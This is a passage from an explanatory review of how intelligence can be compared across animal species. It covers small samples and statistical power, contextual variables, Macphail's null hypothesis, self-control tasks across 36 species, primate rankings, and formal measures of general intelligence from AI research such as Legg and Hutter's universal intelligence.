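Many of these disagreements would be easier to resolve with more animals. Bohn's team cites a median sample size of seven in primate studies. Seven animals can be enough to show that a species can do something, because researchers can give each animal many trials, but they are far too few for studying how abilities relate to each other. With seven animals, a correlation has to be above 0.75 or below −0.75 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, the study has about a 10% chance of finding a significant result, and any significant positive correlation it finds will be at least two and a half times the true value.

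Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues estimated power using data from 28 papers that combined results on learning, memory and decision-making in animals. They treated the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true effect, then repeated the calculation after correcting for publication bias.

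| Measure for individual studies | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 17% | 9% |
| Typical exaggeration of significant effects | 2.9 times | 7.8 times |
| Chance that a significant effect has the wrong direction | 2.7% | 9.9% |

Combining studies helped, but 18 of the 31 average effects that were significant at first lost significance after the correction. The exact figures depend on treating one average as the true effect for many species and procedures, so the method underestimates the power of an individual study of a species with an unusually large effect.

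If the studies in the fitness review also had an average power of about 17%, most of them would have missed a real link, so the 71% of results that were non-significant would not show that cognition is irrelevant to fitness. But 29% of the results were significant, more than the 17% expected even if every link were real. Either those studies had more power than is typical of the field, or researchers were more likely to publish significant results.

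Samples also shrink when animals stop taking part. Only 31 of the 200 pheasants completed all 290 trials, and they may have been hungrier or bolder than the rest. Mizuno and colleagues warn that dropping non-finishers can make effects look larger and exclude animals that perform badly or approach the task differently.

Researchers are usually advised to test about 250 subjects to get stable correlations, several times the number of chimpanzees in the executive function study. For most primates, laboratories could reach that number only by pooling their animals. Pooling would increase statistical power but also mix animals with different upbringings and experience of testing. The sanctuary that scored higher on one inhibition task scored lower on another, so researchers would have to check that a task works the same way at every site before combining the scores.

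## Can species with different bodies and senses be placed on one scale?

Even two groups of chimpanzees can respond differently to the same task, and a chimpanzee and a goldfish will differ far more. The goldfish has no hands, senses its surroundings differently and wants different food. A common scale requires measurement invariance, which means that equally able animals get equal expected scores whatever their group.

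In 1965, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman called features of a test situation that affect scores but aren't part of the ability tested "contextual variables". Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote his list: "sensory demand, motor demand, degree of hunger, or attractiveness of reward". Researchers cannot simply make these equal for every species. A day without food, for example, is serious for a mouse but trivial for a goldfish. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argues that it makes no sense even to compare how hungry two species are.

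Bitterman's solution was to vary the test conditions systematically. Suppose rats solve a problem for food and fish do not. Researchers repeat the test with fish at several levels of hunger. If the fish fail at every level, while rats succeed across a wide range, hunger is an unlikely explanation. The researchers then vary the reward, the signals and the movement required in the same way, until a difference in intelligence is the only plausible explanation left.

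The method is slow, and Macphail notes that researchers have rarely used it. Testing five levels of each of four variables takes about 20 experiments if researchers change one variable at a time. If the variables interact, so that a fish succeeds only with the right food and the right signal together, there are 625 combinations to try (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

Bitterman also proposed comparing patterns instead of raw scores. A slow swimmer will always take longer than a fast runner, but researchers can still ask whether the same changes speed up or slow down both animals.

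### The goldfish that did not slow down

One such comparison tested how animals react when a reward shrinks. Rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets, and then the experimenter cut the reward to 16. The rats abruptly became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish did not slow down when their reward fell from 40 worms to four. Bitterman concluded that rats expect a particular reward and that fish do not. On this view, fish learn only to make a response to a signal, and cannot learn that one thing goes with another.

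Bitterman's later work contradicted this. Goldfish nosed a target that showed a white line on a coloured background, such as a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. They then learned to choose between the two colours alone, and finally between the two lines alone. They learned the line choice faster if the correct line had originally appeared with the correct colour, so they must have connected the line with the colour.

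Rats do not always show the disappointment effect. When researchers replace a strong sugar solution with a weak one, rats show the effect in how they drink the solution but not in how they behave in a runway. Young rats showed a large effect with milk but only a marginal one with food pellets. If a single species shows the effect in some tests but not others, the absence of the effect in goldfish is weak evidence of a difference in intelligence.

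### Macphail's null hypothesis

Macphail reviewed the research on vertebrates and concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence between non-human species, whether qualitative (one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks) or quantitative (both have it but one uses it better). Macphail therefore proposed that scientists accept the null hypothesis that no such differences exist. Humans were the exception, because they have a specialised ability to acquire language, which helps them solve all kinds of problems.

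Macphail's hypothesis is about general problem-solving, and it allows species to have specialised skills. Songbirds, for example, learn songs, unlike many other birds. If both groups did equally well on a wide range of other problems, Macphail would conclude that song learning was irrelevant to general intelligence.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because failure is weaker evidence than success. If chimpanzees solve a problem and pigeons fail it, the test may not have suited the pigeons. In 1981, for example, researchers found that pigeons did worse than rats in a radial maze, where food lies at the ends of several arms and the animal must remember which arms it has already emptied. Macphail suspected that contextual variables explained the difference. Another team made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the rats in the original study. Macphail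 describes the history of the field as largely one of "demonstrating in various species capacities previously denied them".

Colombo and Scarf give a more detailed case. A pigeon sees a sample shape and must then peck whichever of two other shapes matches it. The bird may learn the general idea of matching, or it may memorise what to do for each display. With n shapes, there are n possible samples, n − 1 wrong alternatives for each and two left-right arrangements, which makes

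2n(n − 1)

displays. Two shapes give four displays to memorise, and three give 12. Researchers can tell the two strategies apart by introducing new shapes, because memorised displays are then useless.

Early studies found little convincing evidence that pigeons could transfer the idea. Pigeons did transfer it once researchers trained them with three shapes and required them to peck the sample 20 times before the alternatives appeared. Monkeys had needed only two shapes and one response to the sample. After these adjustments, both species transferred well to a new colour and a new shape, but failed when the test used two new shapes. This shared weakness, along with the shared strength, makes it more likely that pigeons and monkeys solved the problem in similar ways.

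Colombo and Scarf accept that the species they reviewed do not differ qualitatively, but argue that they differ quantitatively. The main difference, in their view, is how carefully researchers must arrange the context before an ability appears. The amount of arrangement needed could therefore serve as a measure, since an animal that matches shapes in almost any set-up is more flexible than one that needs special training. But researchers are primates too, and may find it easier to design set-ups that suit monkeys. A fair comparison would also have to count the adjustments monkeys would need in a test designed for pigeons.

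Macphail's demand for repeated failures also drew objections. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas called this demand unfair because failures are hard to publish. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* is more sympathetic to the hypothesis but concedes that it may be impossible to disprove, because researchers can never be sure that every contextual variable suits the species. Macphail had acknowledged in 1985 that no finite list of these variables exists.

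The lack of a demonstrated difference is also weak evidence that no difference exists, because small studies often miss real differences. The hypothesis is more useful as a rule for research, because when someone blames an animal's failure on the maze or the number of pecks, other researchers can change that feature and see whether the animal succeeds.

Differences in the pattern of results are the best evidence against the hypothesis, because they are harder to explain by context. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites research in which monkeys learned to sort images faster when the rule depended on a single visual feature, so that it helped to attend to that feature and ignore the rest. Pigeons showed no such advantage. Low motivation would probably slow pigeons on both kinds of rule, so it does not easily explain why they found neither easier. The result could still reflect a difference in how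 pigeons see the images. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that research on birds also supports real differences in intelligence between species.

### Two tasks for 36 species

In 2014, Evan MacLean's team compared 36 species directly by testing 567 animals on the cylinder task and the A-not-B task, which the researchers presented as tests of self-control. Great apes did best. Species with larger brains tended to score higher, and absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than brain size relative to body size. The size of a species' social groups was not a strong predictor.

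A common scale would look much more realistic if one physical measurement predicted performance across so many species, but 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) used the same procedure to give the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows. The table combines some of their results with MacLean's.

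| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 66.6 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | 2.9 |

Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, although a jackdaw's brain is about one ninety-fourth the size of a gorilla's. Yet among the ten bird species with data, those with larger brains tended to score higher. Brain volume therefore helps predict scores within birds and within primates, but a given volume does not correspond to the same score in both groups. This may be because birds such as crows and parrots have very densely packed neurons in the forebrain. Using neuron counts instead of brain volume might bring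 the two groups closer together, but Kabadayi and colleagues did not have the data to check.

Ravens and chimpanzees both scored at the maximum, so their similar scores do not establish that they have equal self-control. Performance on the task also depends on experience. Four of the seven bird species in MacLean's study improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about the apparatus. The birds that Kabadayi and colleagues tested had encountered transparent objects since they were young, so their lead over other birds may partly reflect this familiarity.

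*Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* reports that cats match great apes on the cylinder task, and attributes differences in performance to the size of the tube rather than the size of the brain. *Learning and motor inhibitory control in crows and domestic chickens* reports that crows did well and chickens did poorly, but suggests that crows may get practice at holding back because they regularly hide food and leave it for later.

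Researchers also disagree about what the cylinder task measures. Many reserve "self-control" for giving up a small reward now to get a larger one later. The cylinder task only requires an animal to stop an unproductive movement, and the food is the same whichever way the animal goes. Michael Beran therefore argues in *The comparative science of "self-control"* that MacLean's results do not show how self-control evolved. The distinction is particularly important for parrots. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* notes that parrots, like apes and corvids, will wait longer than most species tested for a better reward. A low cylinder score would not show that a parrot lacked self-control in this more demanding sense.

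The A-not-B results are weaker still, because each animal had only one trial and nine species never took the test. As Kabadayi and colleagues understand the scoring, MacLean's team also counted choosing the third cup, which was always empty, as a failure of inhibition, although this mistake does not come from the habit of choosing the cup that used to hold the food.

*Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?* (2016), by Sarah Jelbert's team, uses the hand-tracking experiment with New Caledonian crows described earlier to challenge MacLean's conclusion about brain size. Species that are used to watching human hands may have an advantage on this test. If those species also tend to have larger brains, the advantage could produce some of the correlation between brain size and scores. The crow experiment shows that this could happen, but it doesn't measure how much of the correlation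 the advantage explains.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* uses MacLean's A-not-B data to reach a different conclusion, that only monkeys and apes can inhibit such responses. They were the only group that chose correctly more often than chance, and the link with brain size held only within that group. The conclusion is too strong, because the comparison with chance covered only three species of bird and one of rodent, and because ravens, jackdaws and crows do so well on the cylinder task that some birds must be capable of inhibition if the task measures it.

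Testing close relatives avoids some of these problems. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, De Petrillo, Nair and colleagues (2022) compared 39 lemurs from four groups chosen to separate the effects of diet and social life. Ruffed lemurs and sifakas live in groups of similar size, but ruffed lemurs eat mostly fruit and sifakas eat mostly leaves. Ring-tailed and mongoose lemurs have similar mixed diets, but ring-tailed lemurs live in large groups with dominance hierarchies, while mongoose lemurs live in small groups built around a pair.

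Each lemur had four A-not-B trials and tests of memory, reversal learning and waiting for a larger reward. Two other tests measured how the lemurs reacted to new objects and how long they kept trying to open a sealed box, because fear or lack of persistence could lower their other scores. Diet predicted performance better than social life did. Because the species had similar bodies and were tested in the same setting, differences in their scores had fewer possible explanations, although sifakas and ruffed lemurs may still differ in how much they want a piece of grape or peanut. The design cannot show how a lemur compares with a crow.

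### When the task suits one species better

A task can also mislead because an animal attends to the wrong part of it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. An experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to search behind the screen, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the dogs were following the container, and several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Repeating the original test with more dogs would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

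Cleaner wrasse, the fish that showed no g in the study described earlier, illustrate how a task can favour a species. In 2012, Lucie Salwiczek's team offered wrasse, chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys two plates of identical food. The experimenter took one of the plates away if the animal didn't eat from it first, so the animal could eat from both only by starting with that plate. Adult wrasse learned the right order quickly and adjusted when the experimenters switched the plates' roles. Most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins were still choosing at chance after 100 trials.

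Wild wrasse face much the same choice every day. Some of the fish they clean are visitors that will leave if they have to wait, while others live nearby and will stay, so a wrasse that serves visitors first gets to eat from both. Young wrasse did not solve the plate task as the adults did, which suggests that experience on the reef matters. The adults' success is good evidence that wrasse can apply a rule from the reef to plates in a tank, but it does little to show that they are more intelligent than apes, which had no reason to learn the rule.

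### Two rankings of primates

Rankings based on many tasks should be less affected by the quirks of any one task. In 2006, as Amici and colleagues recount, Robert Deaner's team combined published laboratory results for 24 genera of primates. Genera that did well in one area, such as memory or tool use, tended to do well in others, and the general factor for genera, G, accounted for about 85% of the variance.

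In 2011, Simon Reader's team used published reports instead of laboratory tasks. They counted reports of 62 primate species using tools, inventing new behaviours, learning from others, deceiving others and extracting hidden food. One factor explained more than 65% of the variance. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) compared the two rankings in 18 genera and found that one explained about 41% of the variation in the other.

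This agreement is important because the two methods have different weaknesses. Badly designed apparatus can distort laboratory scores, while the number of scientists watching can affect how much behaviour is recorded in the wild. But tool use counts in both rankings and favours species with skilful hands, so some of the agreement may reflect hand skill rather than intelligence. Deaner's team also had to combine studies that used different procedures and covered some species much better than others.

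Amici and colleagues found less support for a common ranking when they analysed individual animals from seven primate species, using more comparable procedures. Consistent differences between species explained 17% of the variance, differences specific to one species in one domain explained another 17%, and the remaining 66% was error. Spider monkeys did especially well at choosing the cloth or string attached to food, and orangutans at inhibition tasks. Overall, the great apes did no better than the three monkey species.

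The 17% is not directly comparable with Deaner's 85%, which is based on species averages, because averaging many animals removes much of the error. When Amici and colleagues analysed species averages, the general part rose to 24% and the domain-specific part to 32%. The general part was about half of the systematic variation in the first analysis and 43% in the second, both well short of 85%.

The choice of tasks probably explains some of the gap. Deaner's data included tool use and learning to tell objects apart, where great apes usually excel, but almost no tests of inhibition. The study by Amici and colleagues covered only seven species, and four of its six experimenters tested only one domain, so differences between domains could partly be differences between experimenters. In a check limited to the three monkey species, which one person had tested, the domain-specific share was still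 13%.

Species do not have to keep the same order on every task for G to exist. Let ρ be the correlation between species' true abilities in two domains. If abilities follow a normal distribution, the probability that two randomly chosen species swap places between the domains is

arccos(ρ)/π

with the angle in radians. When general and domain-specific differences are equally large, as Amici and colleagues estimated, ρ is 0.5 and a third of pairs swap places. Even if ρ were 0.85, about 18% would. A few striking reversals are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. To measure how strong it is, researchers need to know how often reversals happen across a large and varied set of tasks.

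### Is there such a thing as "one cognition"?

Bräuer and colleagues object more fundamentally to a common ranking. In their view, using tools, cooperating, following a pointing hand and understanding what others see evolved independently, each in response to particular pressures. They criticise several popular theories for assuming that one cause made a species clever in general. The social intelligence hypothesis, for instance, attributes primate intelligence to the demands of living in complex groups. Bräuer and colleagues accept that each theory has some support, but argue that researchers expect these skills to occur together because they do in humans.

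Critics of a single scale rely mainly on evidence of uneven performance. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises their case studies of chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows. Each species is highly sophisticated in one domain but poor in others that researchers generally expect to go with it. The review also discusses species that outdo humans at navigating, recognising patterns or waiting for a reward. A scale that treats human performance as the maximum would not capture these advantages.

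When species do well in some domains and poorly in others, any single score depends on how much each domain counts. Suppose one species scores 9 on social tasks and 3 on physical ones, while another scores 4 and 7. The first ranks higher if social tasks make up more than 44% of the total weight, and the second ranks higher below that. Nothing about the animals determines the right weight. In practice, it often depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers happened to include.

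The strongest reply is that many animals can learn things for which evolution could not have prepared them. Pigeons can learn to match coloured shapes, for example, and goldfish can learn to nose targets for food. Macphail argues that studying an animal's natural specialities can never show whether it also has a general ability, so researchers have to give it arbitrary problems. Some biologists answer that success on such problems is a by-product of specialised skills. If so, different specialities should produce different by-products, but Macphail points out that very different species learn in strikingly similar ways.

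This reply supports a general ability to learn. Macphail suggests this ability could consist largely of forming associations, since detecting what causes what is useful in every environment. Bräuer and colleagues could accept that all vertebrates share this ability and still argue that the more complex skills evolved separately.

Shultz and Dunbar studied those more complex skills by recording whether primates from 68 genera showed each of 11 kinds of behaviour. One component explained 52% of the variance and included both technical behaviours, such as tool use and innovation, and social ones, such as deception, forming coalitions and breaking up fights. A second component consisted mainly of cooperation in raising young. If technical and social skills had evolved independently, they should not have clustered on the first component. Shultz and Dunbar conclude that much of primate cognition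 is domain-general.

They also admit that nobody knows what kind of thinking most of these behaviours require. Their first component explained only about 13% of the variation in Deaner's laboratory ranking. Amici and colleagues note that separate skills can evolve together if the same way of life favours all of them. The evidence counts against these skills having evolved fully independently in primates, but it does not show that one ability underlies the whole cluster. It is also weak evidence about dogs and crows, which differ from primates in body and way of life much more than primates differ from each other.

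The two sides disagree more about which problems to set than about how to run the tests. Bräuer and colleagues want experiments to use the senses an animal relies on, such as smell in dogs, and Macphail wants to rule out failures caused by testing an animal through an unsuitable sense. An experimenter could satisfy both by giving a dog an arbitrary problem that uses smells. But Bräuer and colleagues also want the problem to resemble one from the animal's natural life, and such a problem cannot show how the animal handles a situation that neither evolution nor experience has prepared it for.

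## How can generality be scored without a fixed list of tasks?

An experimenter could set an unlimited number of problems, but any test battery contains only a few. Computer scientists have tried to address this by defining scores that cover all possible problems, or all problems up to some level of difficulty. They developed these scores mainly for artificial intelligence, but most are meant to apply to animals too.

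### A score over every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment sends the subject observations and rewards, and the subject responds with actions. They borrowed rewards from animal training because an arbitrary machine, like a rat, may not understand instructions.

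Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give an example of a test environment. A chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and can press one of three buttons. It gets a banana if it presses the button that matches the ball's cell. Nobody explains this rule, so the chimpanzee has to work it out from which presses earn a banana. Changing the rule would create a different environment.

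Legg and Hutter's score adds up a subject's performance in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the subject π, and μ is one environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the subject can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it.

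There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. In this formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1/128 as much as one that takes 3. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it did well in one fairly complex environment and could do nothing in the simple ones. A basic program that remembers which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Unlike g or IQ, the score does not depend on how other subjects perform.

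Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting. The objection is particularly strong for animals. A preference for simple explanations may help a jay learn, but that does not mean most of the problems it faces have short descriptions.

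Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some programs never stop running, and no general method can identify them all. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, each of which can go on forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

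The score also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Mazes would count as simpler in a language with a built-in maze command, because the programs describing them would be shorter. A program can translate one general-purpose language into another, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most the length of the translator. But even a 20-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million (2^20). Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two subjects scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent subjects if the machine is simple.

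Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. A score meant to cover everything would therefore depend mostly on a few trivial problems, and the choice of reference machine would determine which ones.

Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment where events are hard to predict, but every subject gets the maximum reward, even one that does nothing.

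### A test that adjusts to its subject

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned the idea into an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment to get a rough score, or continue to get a better one. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure based on a program's length and how long it takes to respond. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the test uses only environments in which random behaviour earns 0 on average and the subject can always affect its later rewards.

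In one type of environment, the subject moves around a grid with two objects called Good and Evil. Its reward rises as it gets closer to Good and falls as it gets closer to Evil. In one of the simplest versions, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right, so a subject that finds Good and keeps moving left earns a reward close to 1. Longer movement patterns make the environment more complex.

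The test proceeds as follows:

1. Set the complexity level ξ (xi) to 1 and the time limit τ (tau) to one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, add 1 to ξ and look again.
3. Let the subject interact with the environment until the time runs out, and record its average reward, r.
4. Change ξ to ξ + ξr/2, make τ half as long again, and return to step 2.

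The test adjusts the complexity of its problems according to the subject's average reward, r. At a complexity of 4, for example, an r of 0.5 raises the level to 5 and an r of −0.5 lowers it to 3. The final score is the average of all the values of r, including the negative ones, so a subject cannot profit by failing on purpose to get easier problems.

The test starts with such short time limits because the examiner may not know how fast the subject is, but this lowers a slow subject's score. An ape, for example, would have little chance to act in the first 35 environments, where the time limit stays below one second. If it scored 0 in all 35 and averaged 0.6 in the next ten, its final score would be 0.13 (6/45). If the test had started at one second, the same ape could have scored near 0.6. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let examiners change the starting values, but scores from tests with different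 starting values are hard to compare. They also offer a version that counts actions instead of time.

Rewards are another difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prefer not to punish animals, so they suggest converting the test's low, middling and high rewards into zero, one and two pieces of fruit for an ape. An ape acting at random could then still get plenty of fruit, the same problem that reduces motivation in two-cup tasks.

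The anYnt project's long-term goal, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, is a practical test for apes, humans and machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not know how long an ape would need to get a reliable score. Since pigeons can need months for a single touchscreen task, a long series of unfamiliar environments might take years.

The project's researchers reported in The Conversation that algorithms had scored better than humans on some versions of the test, and took this as a sign that they needed more general tests. But Legg and Hutter had already suggested that humans might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Researchers who reject every test that humans do badly on are still using human intelligence as the standard, but if they accept such results, they need other evidence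 that the test measures intelligence.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Neither score takes account of how the subject came to be good at a problem. An animal that inherits a solution gets as much credit as one that works it out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet tried to correct for this by turning the idea of efficiency in acquiring skills into a formula. Leaving out the weights for different skills and training histories, the formula is

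intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far a good solution goes beyond what the subject's training would suggest. P is priors, the part of the solution the subject had from the start. E is experience, the relevant information it gained while learning.

Suppose two birds reach the same level of skill on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.6. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1. A researcher who ignored the priors would get 3 for the first bird and 6 for the second, and would conclude that the second was more intelligent.

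To use the formula on real animals, researchers would need to know how much of each solution evolution had supplied. Nobody knows this for the cleaner wrasse in the plate task. Comparing adults with young fish cannot settle it, because they may differ in maturity as well as experience. Researchers would also need to know what each animal had learned before the test. Raising animals together, as van Horik's team did with its pheasants, makes their experience more similar but does not measure it. Even with complete life histories, researchers could not calculate the exact values, because Chollet defines these quantities using shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do.

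The definition is still useful for planning experiments. Chollet recommends comparing systems with similar priors, and his ARC puzzles for AI follow this principle by assuming only basic knowledge, such as counting. For animals, the principle favours comparing close relatives with similar upbringings. It gives little help in comparing a crow with an ape, because researchers have no agreed way to measure what each inherited.

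### Separating capability from generality

Because no real subject has the resources to solve everything, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose that a fully general subject solves all problems up to some level of difficulty. This lets them separate capability (how difficult the problems are that a subject can solve) from generality (how evenly it succeeds on problems of the same difficulty). They do not try to correct for inheritance or experience.

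Let h be the difficulty of a problem and ψ(h) the proportion of problems at that difficulty that the subject solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on where the successes fall. The next quantity, M, gives more weight to successes on harder problems:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

The spread S and the generality Γ are then

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

If a subject solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing above it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. If another subject has the same capability but misses some easy problems and solves some harder ones instead, M is higher and generality is lower.

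Suppose problem difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One subject solves everything up to 5 and nothing above, another solves half the problems at every level, and a third fails everything up to 5 and solves everything above.

| Subject | Capability (Ψ) | M | Spread (S) | Generality (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
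| Solves everything above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

All three subjects would also have the same average score if the test had equal numbers of problems at each difficulty level. But anyone who knew a problem's difficulty could predict whether the first subject would solve it, and could only guess about the second.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also convert spread to a scale from −1 to +1, called normalised generality (γ), so that they can compare tests with different ranges of difficulty. Their printed formula takes the square root of a negative number for any subject more general than the second one in the table. Without the root, it simplifies to

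γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

where q is the highest difficulty in the test. The three subjects then score +1, 0 and −1, as the scale requires.

These measures have the advantage that they can describe a single animal. Each of the invented reds from the first section could have a capability and a generality, even though the reds had no g. However, the measures do not show how an animal solves the problems. The invented greys, with their separate inherited routines, would look perfectly general on a test of the listed tasks.

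The second subject's results also have more than one possible explanation. It might solve every spatial problem and no social ones, be equally unreliable at both, or even be guessing. On a two-cup task, an animal that always guesses will be right about half the time at every level, which gives it a capability of 5 out of 10. Guessing can also hide generality. If the first subject guessed on the problems it could not solve, its capability would rise from 5 to 7.5 and its spread from 0 to 2.5. Researchers can avoid both errors by correcting the scores for guessing before calculating either measure.

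### What the measures show about animals

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their method to existing results from animals, people and machines. The last column of the table shows whether more capable subjects also tended to be more general.

| Subjects and test | How the researchers set difficulty | Average γ | Correlation of γ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rats, remembering smells | Number of smells to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
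| 53 orangutans, five physical tasks | Ranking of scores | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Humans, chimpanzees and orangutans, Primate Cognition Test Battery | Reference distribution of scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Humans, macaques and neural networks, recognising objects | Amount of image distortion | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 496 people, mazes | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. Researchers often score this task by counting a rat's correct choices before its first mistake, which makes sense if its memory works well until it is full and then fails. But for most of the rats, accuracy declined only slightly as the number of smells grew, both before and after any supposed limit. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the number of smells is a poor guide to whether a rat will choose correctly, which casts doubt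 on whether the task measures a fixed memory capacity. This is the most informative of their animal results because they could define difficulty without using the rats' scores.

The method makes high values likely, so the orangutans' figure of 0.74 is less impressive than it seems. It turns each task into a series of thresholds based on the ranking of scores. An orangutan that passes a high threshold on a task must also pass all the lower ones, so its results on any one task look perfectly general. Only differences between tasks can reduce its generality. If the thresholds are fine enough, the spread is the standard deviation of the animal's ranks across the tasks.

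Even unrelated abilities would therefore produce a high average. If orangutans' ranks on five tasks were independent and evenly distributed, the average γ would be about 0.72 with the simplified formula, and about 0.84 if the square root is kept with its sign adjusted. Tied scores would change these figures somewhat. So the reported 0.74 is not good evidence that orangutans who do well on one physical task also do well on others. The 0.91 for the primate battery should be read with similar caution, because the researchers again built the levels of difficulty from a distribution of scores.

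In the object recognition test, subjects briefly saw a distorted image and then chose which of two clear images matched it. Humans were the most capable and the most general. On the easiest problems, humans and macaques were always more than 60% correct, but none of the six neural networks were. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the very high correlation of 0.92 may be due to the test's narrow range of difficulty. The human results were also averages from 1,472 people, while the macaque results came from five monkeys.

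The correlations for rats and orangutans are too uncertain to show whether capability and generality go together in animals. With ten rats, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.52 to 0.72.

### Who decides what is difficult?

The choice of difficulty measure can change the conclusions even when the answers stay the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues showed this with 419 computer programs that sorted iris flowers into three species. They first treated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By this measure, more capable programs tended to be less general (correlation −0.32). When they instead measured difficulty by the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the correlation became slightly positive (0.11). The most capable program also changed, from a neural network to a linear discriminant,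 a simpler statistical method.

Differences between species make this problem worse. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than with their other senses, so a problem that is easy for a rat may be hard for a monkey, and vice versa. Suppose an animal solves every problem that is easy for its own species and none of the hard ones. If researchers used another species' order of difficulty, and that order were exactly reversed, they would give the animal the lowest possible generality. Using each species' own order would avoid this, but a capability of 5 would then mean something different for a rat than for a monkey.

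Scores also depend on the mix of problems. Suppose an animal solves every spatial problem and nothing else. If half the problems at each level are spatial, its capability is 5 and its spread is 5. If 90% are spatial, its capability is 9 and its spread is 3, although the animal is the same. Its normalised generality is 0 in both cases.

Choosing problems at random from all computable environments would still require judgement, because the choice of reference machine affects which environments are likely to appear. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also point out that such a sample would almost never include other intelligent agents. It would therefore leave out social problems, on which Herrmann and colleagues found the largest differences between children and apes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose adding other agents deliberately, so researchers would again have to decide how much social problems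 should count.

There is some evidence that researchers can measure difficulty without relying on subjects' scores. In a test of letter series, such as a, d, g, j, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated difficulty from the length and running time of the programs that could produce each series. The calculated difficulty predicted fairly well which series people would solve. The 48 people tested had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Two specialised programs were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on regular steps through the alphabet but failed easier ones with other patterns.

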